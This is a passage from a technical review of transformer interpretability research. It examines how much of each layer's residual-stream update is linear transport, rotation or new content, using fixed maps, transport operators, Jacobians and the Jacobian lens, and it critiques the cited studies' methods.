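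Predictability is therefore closer to an upper limit on transport than to an estimate of it. It is an imperfect limit, because a layer could re-express content nonlinearly, and Yoo's local maps show that a more flexible map predicts more. Oskin's discussion treats the figure as a bound on how much of a model's work could be transport, but the abstract omits this qualification and describes the rest of the model as carrying out a fixed linear map.

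The next premise is the measured score, which is 55% by squared length. That is a narrow majority, and a modest constant vector or a modest amount of linear computation would be enough to bring transport below half.

The result for rotations is stronger support. A rotation cannot delete anything, and it cannot compute a sum without also keeping enough information to recover the original terms, so the rotation's 40% of squared length is a better estimate of transport in the strict sense than the full map's 55%. That is still a large share, but saying that about two fifths of a layer's update is a change of coordinates is different from saying that three quarters of it is transport.

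Oskin also argues by elimination. Only a few dozen of the model's 46,080 components (single feed-forward units and single channels of attention heads) account for most of the predicted token's score, so the others must be doing something else, possibly storing information for later tokens. Oskin tests this by keeping only those few dozen components at a position and comparing the damage to later tokens with that from keeping an equally small random set. The damage is nearly the same out to 512 tokens, and Oskin concludes that the other components are not mainly storing information for later tokens.

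This comparison can't support that conclusion. Both conditions remove more than 99% of the components at the position, so if those components stored information for later, both would destroy it and do equal damage. The size of the damage is more informative: the loss on the next 16 tokens rises by a median of 0.09 when the important components stay and 0.07 when the random ones do, against a normal loss of about 3.2. So one position's contribution to later tokens does seem modest, though not for the reason Oskin gives.

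The other possible explanation is that the components promote rival tokens. Oskin finds that a runner-up token also has only dozens of components supporting it, which leaves tens of thousands unexplained, and infers by elimination that these move and organize content. Even counting components that matter only because later layers use what they add, Oskin finds that a prediction draws on just 1 to 3% of the model's components. But the argument leaves out the possibility that many of the others compute features that are useful for other texts.

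### Replacing a layer with its map

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention in which Oskin replaces what one layer adds at the position of interest with the fixed map's prediction. All other positions compute normally, and the later layers receive the altered state. The model still produces the same token on a median of 92% of predictions.

This shows that the map's errors are usually harmless when they occur in one layer at one position. However, the experiment uses predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, which are harder to change than close calls. It also measures only whether the top token changed, so the model's confidence could fall considerably without affecting the result.

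The bigger problem is that Oskin does not report, alongside the substitution result, how often the model keeps its token when the layer is skipped. If it did so on 90% of predictions, almost none of the 92% would be due to the map. This is plausible because one update is often short compared with the stream, and later layers can partly compensate for a missing one. A second useful control would be to add the layer's average update instead, which would show how much of the map's accuracy depends on the particular state rather than on a constant vector.

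Another experiment in the same paper comes close to the missing comparison, but for all layers at once. When the maps replace every layer at the position, the model produces its usual token on about a quarter of predictions. When the layers are removed without replacement, so that only the token's embedding reaches the output, it does so on 12%. The two figures come from different samples of predictions, so the comparison is rough, but the maps seem to preserve more of the model's predictions than removing the layers does.

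Still, a quarter is low. With maps in every layer, attention delivers nothing to the position, so the final state is simply

$$A_{12} A_{11} \cdots A_1 h_0$$

which depends only on the current token and its place in the text. No word before it can have any influence. Some next tokens are predictable from the current one alone, and these may account for most of the quarter. Each layer can therefore do without its unpredicted part at one position much of the time, but the model cannot do without all of them together. This is what we'd expect if the part that the map misses contains most of the context.

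In a related comparison, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found that removing a few of the most linear layers did little damage, which suggests that skipping a layer is a hard baseline to beat. Replacing those layers with linear maps did even less damage, but the researchers also trained the maps to imitate the original layers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. A fixed map probably does preserve more than skipping a layer, but it's unclear how much of Oskin's 92% depends on the map.

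### How far the coordinates turn

Concept directions turn by about 29° per layer. The rotation that Oskin fitted to ordinary states also predicts this movement, with an R-squared of 0.93, compared with 0.76 if we assume the directions stay fixed. The R-squared is between 0.933 and 0.938 in every model Oskin measured, so the result does not depend on one random seed.

Since chance alone produces large angles in a space this wide, Oskin also checks the size of the whole rotation. If a rotation $R$ turned everything in a space of $d$ dimensions by an angle $\theta$, its distance from the identity would be

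$$\lVert R - I \rVert = \sqrt{2d(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

For a turn of 29° in 768 dimensions, the distance is 13.9, well below the distance of about 39 expected by chance between two unrelated rotations.

The angle by which the stream turns per layer depends on which vectors one follows, and the 29° figure applies only to concept directions. In the September paper, Oskin finds 10° to 18° for the states above the first layer and 56° for tables of token vectors, which record the average input to each layer's feed-forward network when a given token is at the position. These figures do not have to agree, because a rotation in 768 dimensions turns up to 384 separate planes, each by its own angle, and the September figures are medians over planes. The concept directions may lie mainly in planes that turn more than the median. The token tables are also taken after normalization, which rescales the coordinates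 differently in each layer.

Attention and the feed-forward networks both contribute to the turn. When each sublayer is measured separately, attention's contribution stays about the same throughout the network, while the feed-forward contribution grows from about a fifth of attention's to several times as much. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* studies the layers' Jacobians, which are not the same as fitted maps. According to Oskin's summary, the Jacobians are mostly rotational in early layers and nearly symmetric in late ones.

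### Whether the network rotates anything

In the same paper that reports this shared turn, Oskin writes that "Rotation is therefore not an operation this network performs." The two statements don't contradict each other because they are about different things.

The statement about rotation concerns how states move away from the output directions early in the network and back towards them at the end. If the model did this by rotating the states, a single rotation should take the states at the start of such a stretch to the states at its end. Between layers 1 and 6, the best rotation captures only a third of the change, and 81% of the resulting state is new. The average length of the state also grows by a factor of 1.59, whereas a rotation leaves length unchanged. Oskin finds the same pattern in the last layers.

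Oskin also looked for exceptions, meaning tokens that the model moves by pure rotation. The test fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common tokens, using about 700,000 positions in each model. The strongest candidates were function words and punctuation marks, but even for these the rotation captured only 20% of the change on average and 50% in the best case.

A state can turn almost rigidly at each step and still end up mostly new, as a simple calculation shows. If every layer rotates all existing content without loss, then adds new content at right angles to it with 20% of the state's squared length, the original content makes up 1/1.2, or 83%, of the squared length after one layer. After five layers it makes up 1/1.2⁵, or 40%. By then the state's length has grown by a factor of 1.58, almost exactly what Oskin measured between layers 1 and 6. Real layers seem to add somewhat more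 than 20%, but the original content's share shrinks in the same way.

The concept directions turn together from layer to layer, but this turn does not bring the answer to the output directions. Oskin's sentence is too broad if read as denying the turn. But it is also correct in a narrower sense, because a transformer layer only adds vectors to the stream and never multiplies it by a rotation matrix. The rotation summarizes how those additions change the state on average.

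The 40% share for rotations covers only the update in a single step. It does not mean that 40% of the information in the final residual stream is early content in new coordinates.

### Evidence from other models

Oskin measured the fixed-map score in two designs with about 125 million parameters each. Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) provide the closest evidence for other models in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*. They studied six instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) on code generation and translation. They used orthogonal Procrustes to split each step between layers into a rotation and a non-rigid remainder, and measured how far the states move relative to their size.

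The states moved furthest in the early and late layers and less in the middle third. Within each model, the pattern was nearly the same across tasks. This is only weak evidence that much of a layer's work is a routine that doesn't depend on the content, because an average distance can stay the same while the underlying vectors change completely.

Bhattacharya and Kolli also found that the size of the rotation is nearly constant across depth, while the non-rigid remainder is largest at the final step. Oskin's calculation suggests that the constant size may be an artifact of the fit, which should be ruled out before concluding that every layer changes coordinates by a similar amount. If the fitted rotations are about as far from the identity as random rotations would be, their size will be near $\sqrt{2d}$ at every layer, whatever the model does. This can easily happen when there are too few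 positions to determine the rotation in every direction. Oskin used about 250,000 states for 768 dimensions, and wider models need more.

The peak at the final step and Oskin's finding that shear is concentrated in the first layer can both be true, because remainder and shear measure different things. Bhattacharya and Kolli's remainder contains everything that a rotation does not predict, including new content, whereas shear contains only what a fixed linear map can predict and a rotation cannot. A last layer that adds a lot of new content would therefore have a large remainder and little shear. Both the movement and the remainder at the final step were larger when the models translated into languages other than English than they were for English. The last step therefore depends on the output language, even though the curves as a whole vary little between tasks.

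Bhattacharya and Kolli present their results as descriptions of geometry, not causal explanations. The results make it plausible that larger models also have a regular, partly rigid movement from layer to layer, but they do not show whether a fixed map would predict 30%, 55% or 80% of an update there. Oskin's score takes little compute to calculate on any open model with the same additive design. Calculating it on larger models, with the average update subtracted and with layer skipping as a control, would answer most of the doubts about the headline figure.

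## Following information across several layers

A fixed map fitted to one layer shows how much of that layer's update is predictable, but not where a particular piece of information in the stream came from. Suppose the state after layer 10 contains a feature that is active on text about gravity. Layer 10 may have computed it, or an earlier layer may have written it and later layers either left it unchanged or re-expressed it.

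One way to follow a feature across several layers is to fit a linear map from the earlier state to the later one and check whether it predicts the feature. Another is to calculate how a small change to the earlier state would alter the later one. These methods can give very different results for the same layers, because an earlier state may predict something that it doesn't cause.

### Predicting a feature from an earlier layer

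Szablewski and Masiak call their maps Activation Transport Operators. An operator takes the state $v_l$ at one position after layer $l$ and predicts the state at the same position $k$ layers later:

$$\hat{v}_{l+k} = T_r v_l + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $T_r$ is a matrix of rank at most $r$. To limit the rank, the researchers factor the matrix by singular value decomposition and keep only the $r$ largest singular values. The map's output then depends on its input only through $r$ numbers, so varying $r$ shows how many such numbers a good prediction needs.

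A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layer supplies the features to test. Each feature $f$ has a direction $d_f$, and the test compares the actual and predicted states along it:

$$a = d_f \cdot v_{l+k}, \qquad \hat{a} = d_f \cdot \hat{v}_{l+k}$$

The score is the held-out R-squared of $\hat{a}$ as a prediction of $a$, over positions where the feature is active. The paper treats the feature as linearly transported from layer $l$ if the score is close to 1, and as synthesized by the layers in between if it is low.

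Like other scores for the whole state, this one includes what the skip connection carries forward unchanged. This works for deciding whether a feature is old, but it means "transported" here covers more than the transported part of a layer's update.

The experiments used states from 250,000 tokens of general text in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model with a residual stream of width 2,304. Szablewski and Masiak scored about 5% of the 16,384 features at each layer, preferring those with a coherent meaning and a strong causal effect. They left out features that were active fewer than ten times in the test data or had an R-squared of −1 or lower. Leaving out the features with the lowest R-squared raises the average R-squared, and features with strong effects may not be typical of the rest.

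At layer 10, many features scored above 0.95 when the operator started one or four layers earlier. Scores fell as the distance grew and were generally lower for later target layers, even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers can add features without removing old ones, whereas later layers have to delete old information to make space.

Layer 21 is an exception to this pattern, because its average score falls until the operator starts ten layers earlier, then rises as the starting layer moves further back. Szablewski and Masiak have no explanation for this. The rise could come from the exclusion rule, if features that fail badly at long distances drop out of the average. It could also be real, since the earliest states mostly encode the current token, and a feature that depends on that token may be easier to read linearly from those states than from the middle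 layers.

They also ran the model with the operator's prediction in place of the real state, on 100 sequences of 256 tokens. They report the resulting damage as a percentage of the damage from setting the state to zero. When they replaced five positions per sequence, the damage stayed below 1.2% for distances under five layers and reached 7.1% at ten layers. When they replaced every position, it was at most 13.5%.

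They describe these losses in performance as marginal, but they measure them against zeroing the state, which is an extreme comparison. Their upper bound of 12.4529 is the natural logarithm of 256,000, the number of tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, so the zeroed model assigns equal probability to every token. If the intact model had a log-perplexity of 3, then 13.5% of the distance to that bound would be about 1.3, which would more than triple perplexity. Short jumps do seem to do little damage, but replacing every position across ten layers probably does more than a marginal amount.

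These results all come from one model, and the limits noted earlier still apply. The same-position operators do not capture what attention brings from other positions, and they count linear combinations of old features as transported.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, studied the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its late layers. They compared feature directions instead of fitting a map. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the closest feature, by cosine similarity, in each of the incoming stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. A feature was probably carried if only its match in the incoming stream is active on the same token, and is probably new if only a match in a sublayer's output is active. After layer 18, the share of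 carried features rises and the share coming from the feed-forward network alone falls.

These results may be compatible, because a feature can have an active predecessor even if its strength changes in a way no linear map predicts. Such a feature would pass the cosine test and fail the operator test. Szablewski and Masiak also scored a small, selected set of features, while Laptev and colleagues sampled from all the active ones. So it's unclear whether Gemma's late layers mostly carry features or mostly make them.

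Laptev and colleagues also tested causality by removing the earlier feature from the state and checking whether the later one switched off. Removing the closest match switched it off much more effectively than removing one drawn at random from the five closest. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because subtracting a vector nearly parallel to the later feature also subtracts that feature from what the skip connection delivers. This is still the correct result for a feature that was only carried forward.

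### The best that any linear map could do

A low score could mean that the information wasn't there or that the operator was badly fitted. Szablewski and Masiak distinguish the two cases by calculating a ceiling from canonical correlations.

They first rescale the earlier and later states so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated, a step called whitening. They then find the direction in the earlier state and the direction in the later state whose values correlate most strongly. The next pair has to be at right angles to the first, and so on for all $d$ dimensions. The correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of

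$$C = \Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{YX}\, \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$$

where $X$ holds the earlier states, $Y$ the later ones, and each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. A linear map of rank $r$ can at best explain a fraction $\rho_i^2$ of the variance in each of the first $r$ directions and nothing in the others. Its R-squared, averaged over all the whitened directions, therefore cannot exceed

$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}}(r) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i^2$$

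Transport efficiency is the operator's R-squared in the whitened space divided by this ceiling. For adjacent layers, it rose almost in proportion to the rank and came close to 1 at full rank. For layers seven and ten apart, it levelled off early and at lower values.

That last result reflects the fit more than the model. At full rank, a plain least-squares map reaches the ceiling exactly on the data used to fit it, because the ceiling is the best linear prediction. Any shortfall must therefore come from the ridge penalty or from errors on new text. The penalty mainly affects directions in which the states hardly vary, and whitening gives these directions the same weight as any others.

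The effective dimension summarizes how many directions take part in linear transport:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

Szablewski and Masiak estimate the size of the subspace that the model uses for linear transport. With layer 10 as the target, their estimate was 2,198 out of 2,304 dimensions for a distance of one layer, 1,453 for seven layers and 1,291 for ten.

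The formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. In a stream of width 4 with squared correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the effective dimension is 2.4 and the full-rank ceiling is 0.5. If all four squared correlations were 0.1, the effective dimension would be 4, even though a linear map could explain only a tenth of the variance. So an effective dimension of 1,291 doesn't mean that 1,291 directions arrive intact after ten layers. The drop from 2,198 shows that linear predictability becomes more uneven with distance, as it would if some directions were carried well and others overwritten.

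### Measuring the effect of a small change

The Jacobian shows what depends on an earlier state, at least for small changes to that state. The operators and the ceiling can't show this because neither involves changing the earlier state. For one block, the Jacobian is the matrix $J_l = \partial h_{l+1} / \partial h_l$, and multiplying the Jacobians of successive blocks gives the effect of a small change across all of them.

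In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026), Fernando and Guitchounts calculated exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The trend already mentioned, from mostly rotational early layers to nearly symmetric late ones, comes from these Jacobians.

Some of the evidence for rotation is weak. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians come in complex-conjugate pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane that the layer rotates while stretching or shrinking it. But a random matrix of width 4,096 would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in such pairs, so the high percentage isn't evidence of learned structure.

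Their measure of symmetry is more informative. It compares the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 output directions of those responses. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. The early layers have low overlap but are not strictly rotations, because a rotation stretches all directions equally and the largest stretch in these layers is about a million times the smallest.

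The symmetry of the late layers comes largely from the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from each Jacobian, leaving only the block's own response, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The block's response also falls with depth, from 96% of the Jacobian's size to 52%. Late layers therefore mostly pass small changes through, but their own response to those changes is still far from symmetric.

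OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, including the randomly initialized model, which served as a control. The overlap in the middle layers was 0.95 before training and 0.65 after. The near-symmetry of the late layers therefore comes mostly from the architecture, while training makes the early and middle layers less symmetric.

Fernando and Guitchounts measure how many directions matter in the product of all the Jacobians. They square its singular values, divide each square by their total to get shares, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. This effective rank is 6.7 for the whole Llama network, compared with about 436 for its last layer alone. It is 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for OLMo, down from 326 before training. They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end".

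This low effective rank need not contradict the more than a thousand effective dimensions of linear transport in Gemma 2, because the two results use different measures, as well as different models and distances. Effective rank weights each direction by its squared amplification. If a network multiplied seven directions by 1,000 and passed the other 4,089 through unchanged, its effective rank would be about 7.1, even though nothing had been lost. Canonical correlations ignore amplification and count every direction equally. The low rank shows that a few kinds of early disturbance dominate the change in the final state, but it doesn't show that all other information disappears.

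Fernando and Guitchounts also traced the low rank to the way directions feed into one another. They split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder that passes activity from some directions to others. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling the remainder lowered the rank to 2.5. Removing it had little effect in the untrained model. Because the experiment altered the matrices and not the running model, it explains the calculated rank but doesn't show how the model would behave if it were changed in the same way.

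### Why the best predictor differs from the average Jacobian

Least squares and an average Jacobian both give one matrix per layer. In a trained model the two matrices can be very different, and a small example shows why.

Suppose the state is a single number that is always close to −1 or +1, each half of the time. A layer outputs −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, with a steep but smooth step at 0. The best linear predictor has a slope of 1 and is almost perfect, which reflects that the input determines the output. But the function is flat near both −1 and +1, so a small change to the state has no effect, and the average Jacobian is 0. This Jacobian is accurate for small changes but not for large ones, since moving the state from −1 to +1 changes the output by 2.

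Oskin's cosine of 0.44 between the two matrices was measured on real states. On synthetic Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance, it was 0.98. So most of the disagreement comes from the non-Gaussian shape of the real states' distribution.

The explanation is a result known as Stein's lemma, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, set out for transformers. Let $f$ be the function from the earlier state $h$ to the later one, and let $p$ be the probability density of $h$. Integration by parts turns the average slope of $f$ into a correlation between $f$ and the slope of the log density:

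$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f(h)\, \nabla \log p(h)^{\top}\right]$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the slope of the log density is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is exactly the least-squares matrix $W^*$. For any other distribution, the slope has a further part $r(h)$, and the gap is

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f)\, r(h)^{\top}\right]$$

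If $f$ is linear the gap is zero whatever the distribution, so it takes both a nonlinear layer and non-Gaussian states to produce one.

Yan and colleagues use this to interpret an average Jacobian as approximating the best linear readout. In Qwen3-8B they found that the gap between the two shrinks towards the output, where fewer layers remain. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real states are far from Gaussian, since a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Oskin's figure supports the objection, because a cosine of 0.44 across a single layer is too low to treat the matrices as interchangeable. Yan and colleagues' estimate of the total error is also hard to interpret, because it adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between slopes, and the two have different units.

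The least-squares fit and the Jacobian can also differ for a reason Stein's lemma does not cover, which is that the later state depends on other positions as well as on $h$. In the sentence about the tired chicken, a least-squares fit includes any part of attention's contribution that the state at "it" happens to predict, even though changing that state would not change what the model has stored at "chicken". The Jacobian excludes this correlation because it holds the earlier states at other positions fixed.

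A good linear predictor is evidence that information was already linearly readable at the earlier layer, but it does not show that later layers used that information. An average Jacobian describes the average effect of small changes to the earlier state, but it is weak evidence of how much of the later state came from the earlier one. The evidence that a feature was carried is much stronger when a map predicts the feature from the earlier state and changing that state also changes the feature.

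### The Jacobian lens

An average Jacobian can also help researchers read intermediate states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find content that a model is in a position to talk about, even if it never does.

For each layer $l$ they calculate

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \right]$$

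This is the effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final state at position $t'$, averaged over all positions $t$, all later positions $t'$ (and $t$ itself), and 1,000 prompts. To read a state, they multiply it by $J_l$, then apply the model's final normalization and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_l$ were the identity, this would be the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one. The Jacobian corrects for how later layers re-express the state's content. It also includes later positions, so unlike the same-position maps, it covers content that reaches the output through attention.

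Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in that prompt. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The lens returned "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In roughly the first third of the model, the readings were mostly noise.

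*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the lens is derived from the model's own local behavior and is not trained to decode tokens. This is an advantage over learned decoders, which might find a prediction that the model itself never extracts, but the averaging used in the lens introduces other problems.

According to Ostrow and colleagues, the average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and in four open models its singular values did differ visibly from the individual ones. They show that the lens's response to a direction $v$ is the product of three quantities:

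$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\; \rho_\tau(v)\; \rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ is how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction strongly promoted "yes" in half of all contexts and suppressed it equally in the other half, $\rho_c$ would be 0 and the lens would miss the effect.

None of the three quantities depends on how much the states vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favors can explain almost none or almost all of the variation in the states, so the lens can't be used to estimate what share of the stream is carried content. It shows where the content tends to lead, and it would respond the same way to content the last layer had just written.

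Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of the position pairs in the average accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. These pairs usually link a position with itself or with a few influential positions. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, the expected intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. This suggests that many of the pairs in the original average add mostly noise.

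Angles between the lens's directions also need care when compared across layers. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that stretching the coordinates at one layer and undoing the stretch in the layers after it would change these angles without changing the model's function. The predicted effect of a given change on a token's score would stay the same, so it is safer to compare between layers.

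### How long an inserted vector keeps its direction

A Jacobian describes only very small changes. Oskin made larger ones in the GPT-2-sized baseline by adding a vector $w$ just before a chosen layer at 10% of positions. The length of $w$ was a tenth of the state's typical length at that depth. The difference between the final states with and without the insertion is $\Delta$, and the cosine between $\Delta$ and $w$ measures how well the vector kept its direction.

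When Oskin added the vector before the second layer, the cosine at the output was only 0.11. It reached 0.81 for insertions in the last third of the network, though insertions before layer 11 gave values from 0.33 to 0.81, depending on the kind of vector. The effects of early insertions also spread more to other positions. When Oskin added vectors at the bottom of the network, the unaltered positions changed 40% as much as the altered ones. For insertions near the top, they changed only 4% as much.

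The cosine can fall to 0.11 even if the whole vector is still present, because the skip connection carries it forward unless some layer cancels it, and the later layers add their responses on top. This would happen if the total response were at right angles to the vector and about nine times as long. Partial cancellation with a smaller response would give the same cosine. The projection of $\Delta$ onto $w$ could distinguish these cases, but the cosine alone cannot.

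Oskin also added vectors before layer 3 and followed them through the rest of the network. The cosine between the added vector and the actual change in the stream fell from 0.89 after one layer to 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. To test whether the vectors were turning with the stream, Oskin rotated them using the rotations fitted to ordinary states. After three layers, the rotated vector's cosine with the actual change was 0.60, lower than the unrotated vector's 0.70. So the concept directions' 29° turn per layer is a poor guide to what happens to an inserted vector. None of the maps Oskin fitted predicted the direction of the layers' response either.

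How well a vector kept its direction also depended on its type. Random vectors kept theirs best at every depth. Vectors along the main directions in which the model's states vary, with the output directions removed, changed the most at seven of the eight depths. Random vectors lie mostly outside the part of the stream that the model uses, so their persistence probably overstates how long the model's own content keeps its original direction.

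## Measuring the new content a layer writes

Measuring new content requires subtracting the transport from a layer's update, but most published measurements of what layers write don't include this step. They use the update's length or its direction relative to the state, which are easy to calculate in a model of any size. Both also depend on transport and on the growth of the residual stream, so they measure new content only roughly.

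### The length of the update

The simplest measure is the length of the update divided by the length of the state. Csordás and colleagues calculated this ratio for Meta's 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. It stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The 8B and 405B versions behaved similarly. In the Qwen 3 models the ratio fell less in late layers, and in the 32B version the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

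Some decline in the length of updates relative to the state would occur whatever the layers do. Normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so in an untrained model all sublayers add vectors of about the same length, while the state keeps growing. If the state starts at zero and every layer adds an equally long vector at right angles to everything before it, the state after layer $l$ is $\sqrt{l}$ times as long as one update, so the update is $1/\sqrt{l}$ of the new state's length. This ratio falls smoothly, by only about 1% between layers 40 and 41, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop in Llama.

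The same calculation explains most of the difference between shallow and deep models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the average ratio of the update to the new state in six models. The last column below shows the average of $1/\sqrt{l}$ over as many layers as each model has.

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Ratio for equal, unrelated updates |
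|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The match is partly luck, because real updates differ in length and are related to each other. Still, the match means the low ratios of deep models are not evidence that their layers add less new content. The measurements also average each state over all the tokens in a passage, which largely cancels content specific to one token and leaves the content that many tokens share. The ratios at single positions could therefore be quite different.

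Comparing whole states is no better a measure of new content. Gahtan and colleagues prove that if all updates are unrelated and vary equally, the similarity between the states after layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is $i/j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The states after layers 30 and 31 would then have a similarity of 0.97, even though layer 31's update was entirely new.

### The direction of the update relative to the state

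Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each update and the incoming state. They interpreted a value near zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing features, and a positive value as strengthening existing ones. In Llama 3.1 70B the cosine was near zero in the first layer, which they attribute to gathering context from neighbouring tokens. It was then mostly positive for a stretch, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle, at about the depth where the relative length drops.

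They state two limits of using the cosine to measure new content. Models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions, along directions that are not quite at right angles, so even an entirely new feature may have a nonzero cosine with the state. Also, if a layer adds a new feature while erasing or strengthening existing content, the new feature does not show up in the cosine.

The second limit is serious because the squared cosine is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the state. For a state of (10, 0) and an update of (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, which would count as erasure, but 90% of the update's squared length is at right angles to the state.

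Transport causes a further problem. If a layer only turns the state by an angle $\theta$, the cosine between its update and the state is

$$\cos(u_l, h_{l-1}) = -\sin(\theta/2)$$

For the 29° turn that Oskin found for concept directions, this is −0.25. A layer that only re-expressed old content would therefore appear to be erasing it. The negative phase in Llama could be erasure, a change of coordinates, or both.

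It's also unclear how much the cosine depends on the text. Csordás and colleagues note that the states of neighbouring layers have cosines close to 1, because a model's states all point in similar directions. The cosine may therefore mostly reflect whether a layer lengthens or shortens the part that all states share. Subtracting the average state first would help separate this effect from changes that depend on the text.

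The pattern seems to recur. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B-Base the outer layers reinforce existing directions, while the middle layers add updates that are closer to orthogonal to the state or oppose it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) located the change from negative to positive in twelve Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks each. In 35 of the 36 cases, it fell between 56% and 75% of the way through the network.

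Hu and colleagues conclude that the depth of this change does not depend on how hard the task is, but their results suggest a small effect. In seven models, the change came later on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, than on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding. It came at the same depth in five models and earlier in none. The tasks also differ in format and length, so difficulty may not be the cause.

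*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a clearer effect in the Pythia models. On a relational reasoning task, the cosine was markedly lower for problems that require chaining more relations, across almost all model sizes and training regimes. The paper interprets this as more novel computation. A lower cosine could also come from more erasure or a larger turn, so the result supports the claim that the layers behave differently on harder problems more strongly than the claim that they add more new content.

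Single feed-forward units seem to show the opposite pattern to whole layers. Llama's layers mostly oppose the state early and strengthen it late. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) uses the weights alone to compare the direction each unit responds to with the direction it adds. The median cosine between the two is highest in the early-middle layers and falls below zero later.

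These findings don't have to conflict. The comparison of weights counts every unit equally, however rarely it is active, and leaves out attention. A gated unit can also have a negative activation, which reverses the direction of what it adds. Oskin found that in gated models nearly half of the components behind a prediction have negative activations. So the weights alone don't show whether a unit strengthens or removes what it responds to.

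### Erasing what the previous layer added

Comparing a layer's update with the previous layer's gives more direct evidence of erasure than comparing it with the whole residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, using about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers add partly opposite vectors, with a cosine similarity that averages about −0.2 and reaches −0.4 for some pairs. Updates from layers further apart do not oppose each other on average.

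A cosine of −0.2 is a modest effect, but it is far from chance in a stream of width 4,096, where the cosine between unrelated random vectors would rarely go beyond ±0.05. If the two updates are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one, and the component that does this accounts for only 4% of the later update's squared length. The average may hide stronger effects in particular directions. Using the layers' Jacobians, Patrawala and colleagues found a group of directions in which the next layer undoes the previous layer's change one for one, and a smaller group in which it strengthens that change.

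Turning coordinates would also produce some cancellation, because re-expressing a vector means subtracting its old version. If every layer turned the stream by 29°, the next layer would cancel about 12% of a newly added vector along its original direction. The layer after that would cancel about 11% more if the turns were unrelated, or about 34% more if they continued in the same planes. Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation two layers on, so turning is probably not the main explanation.

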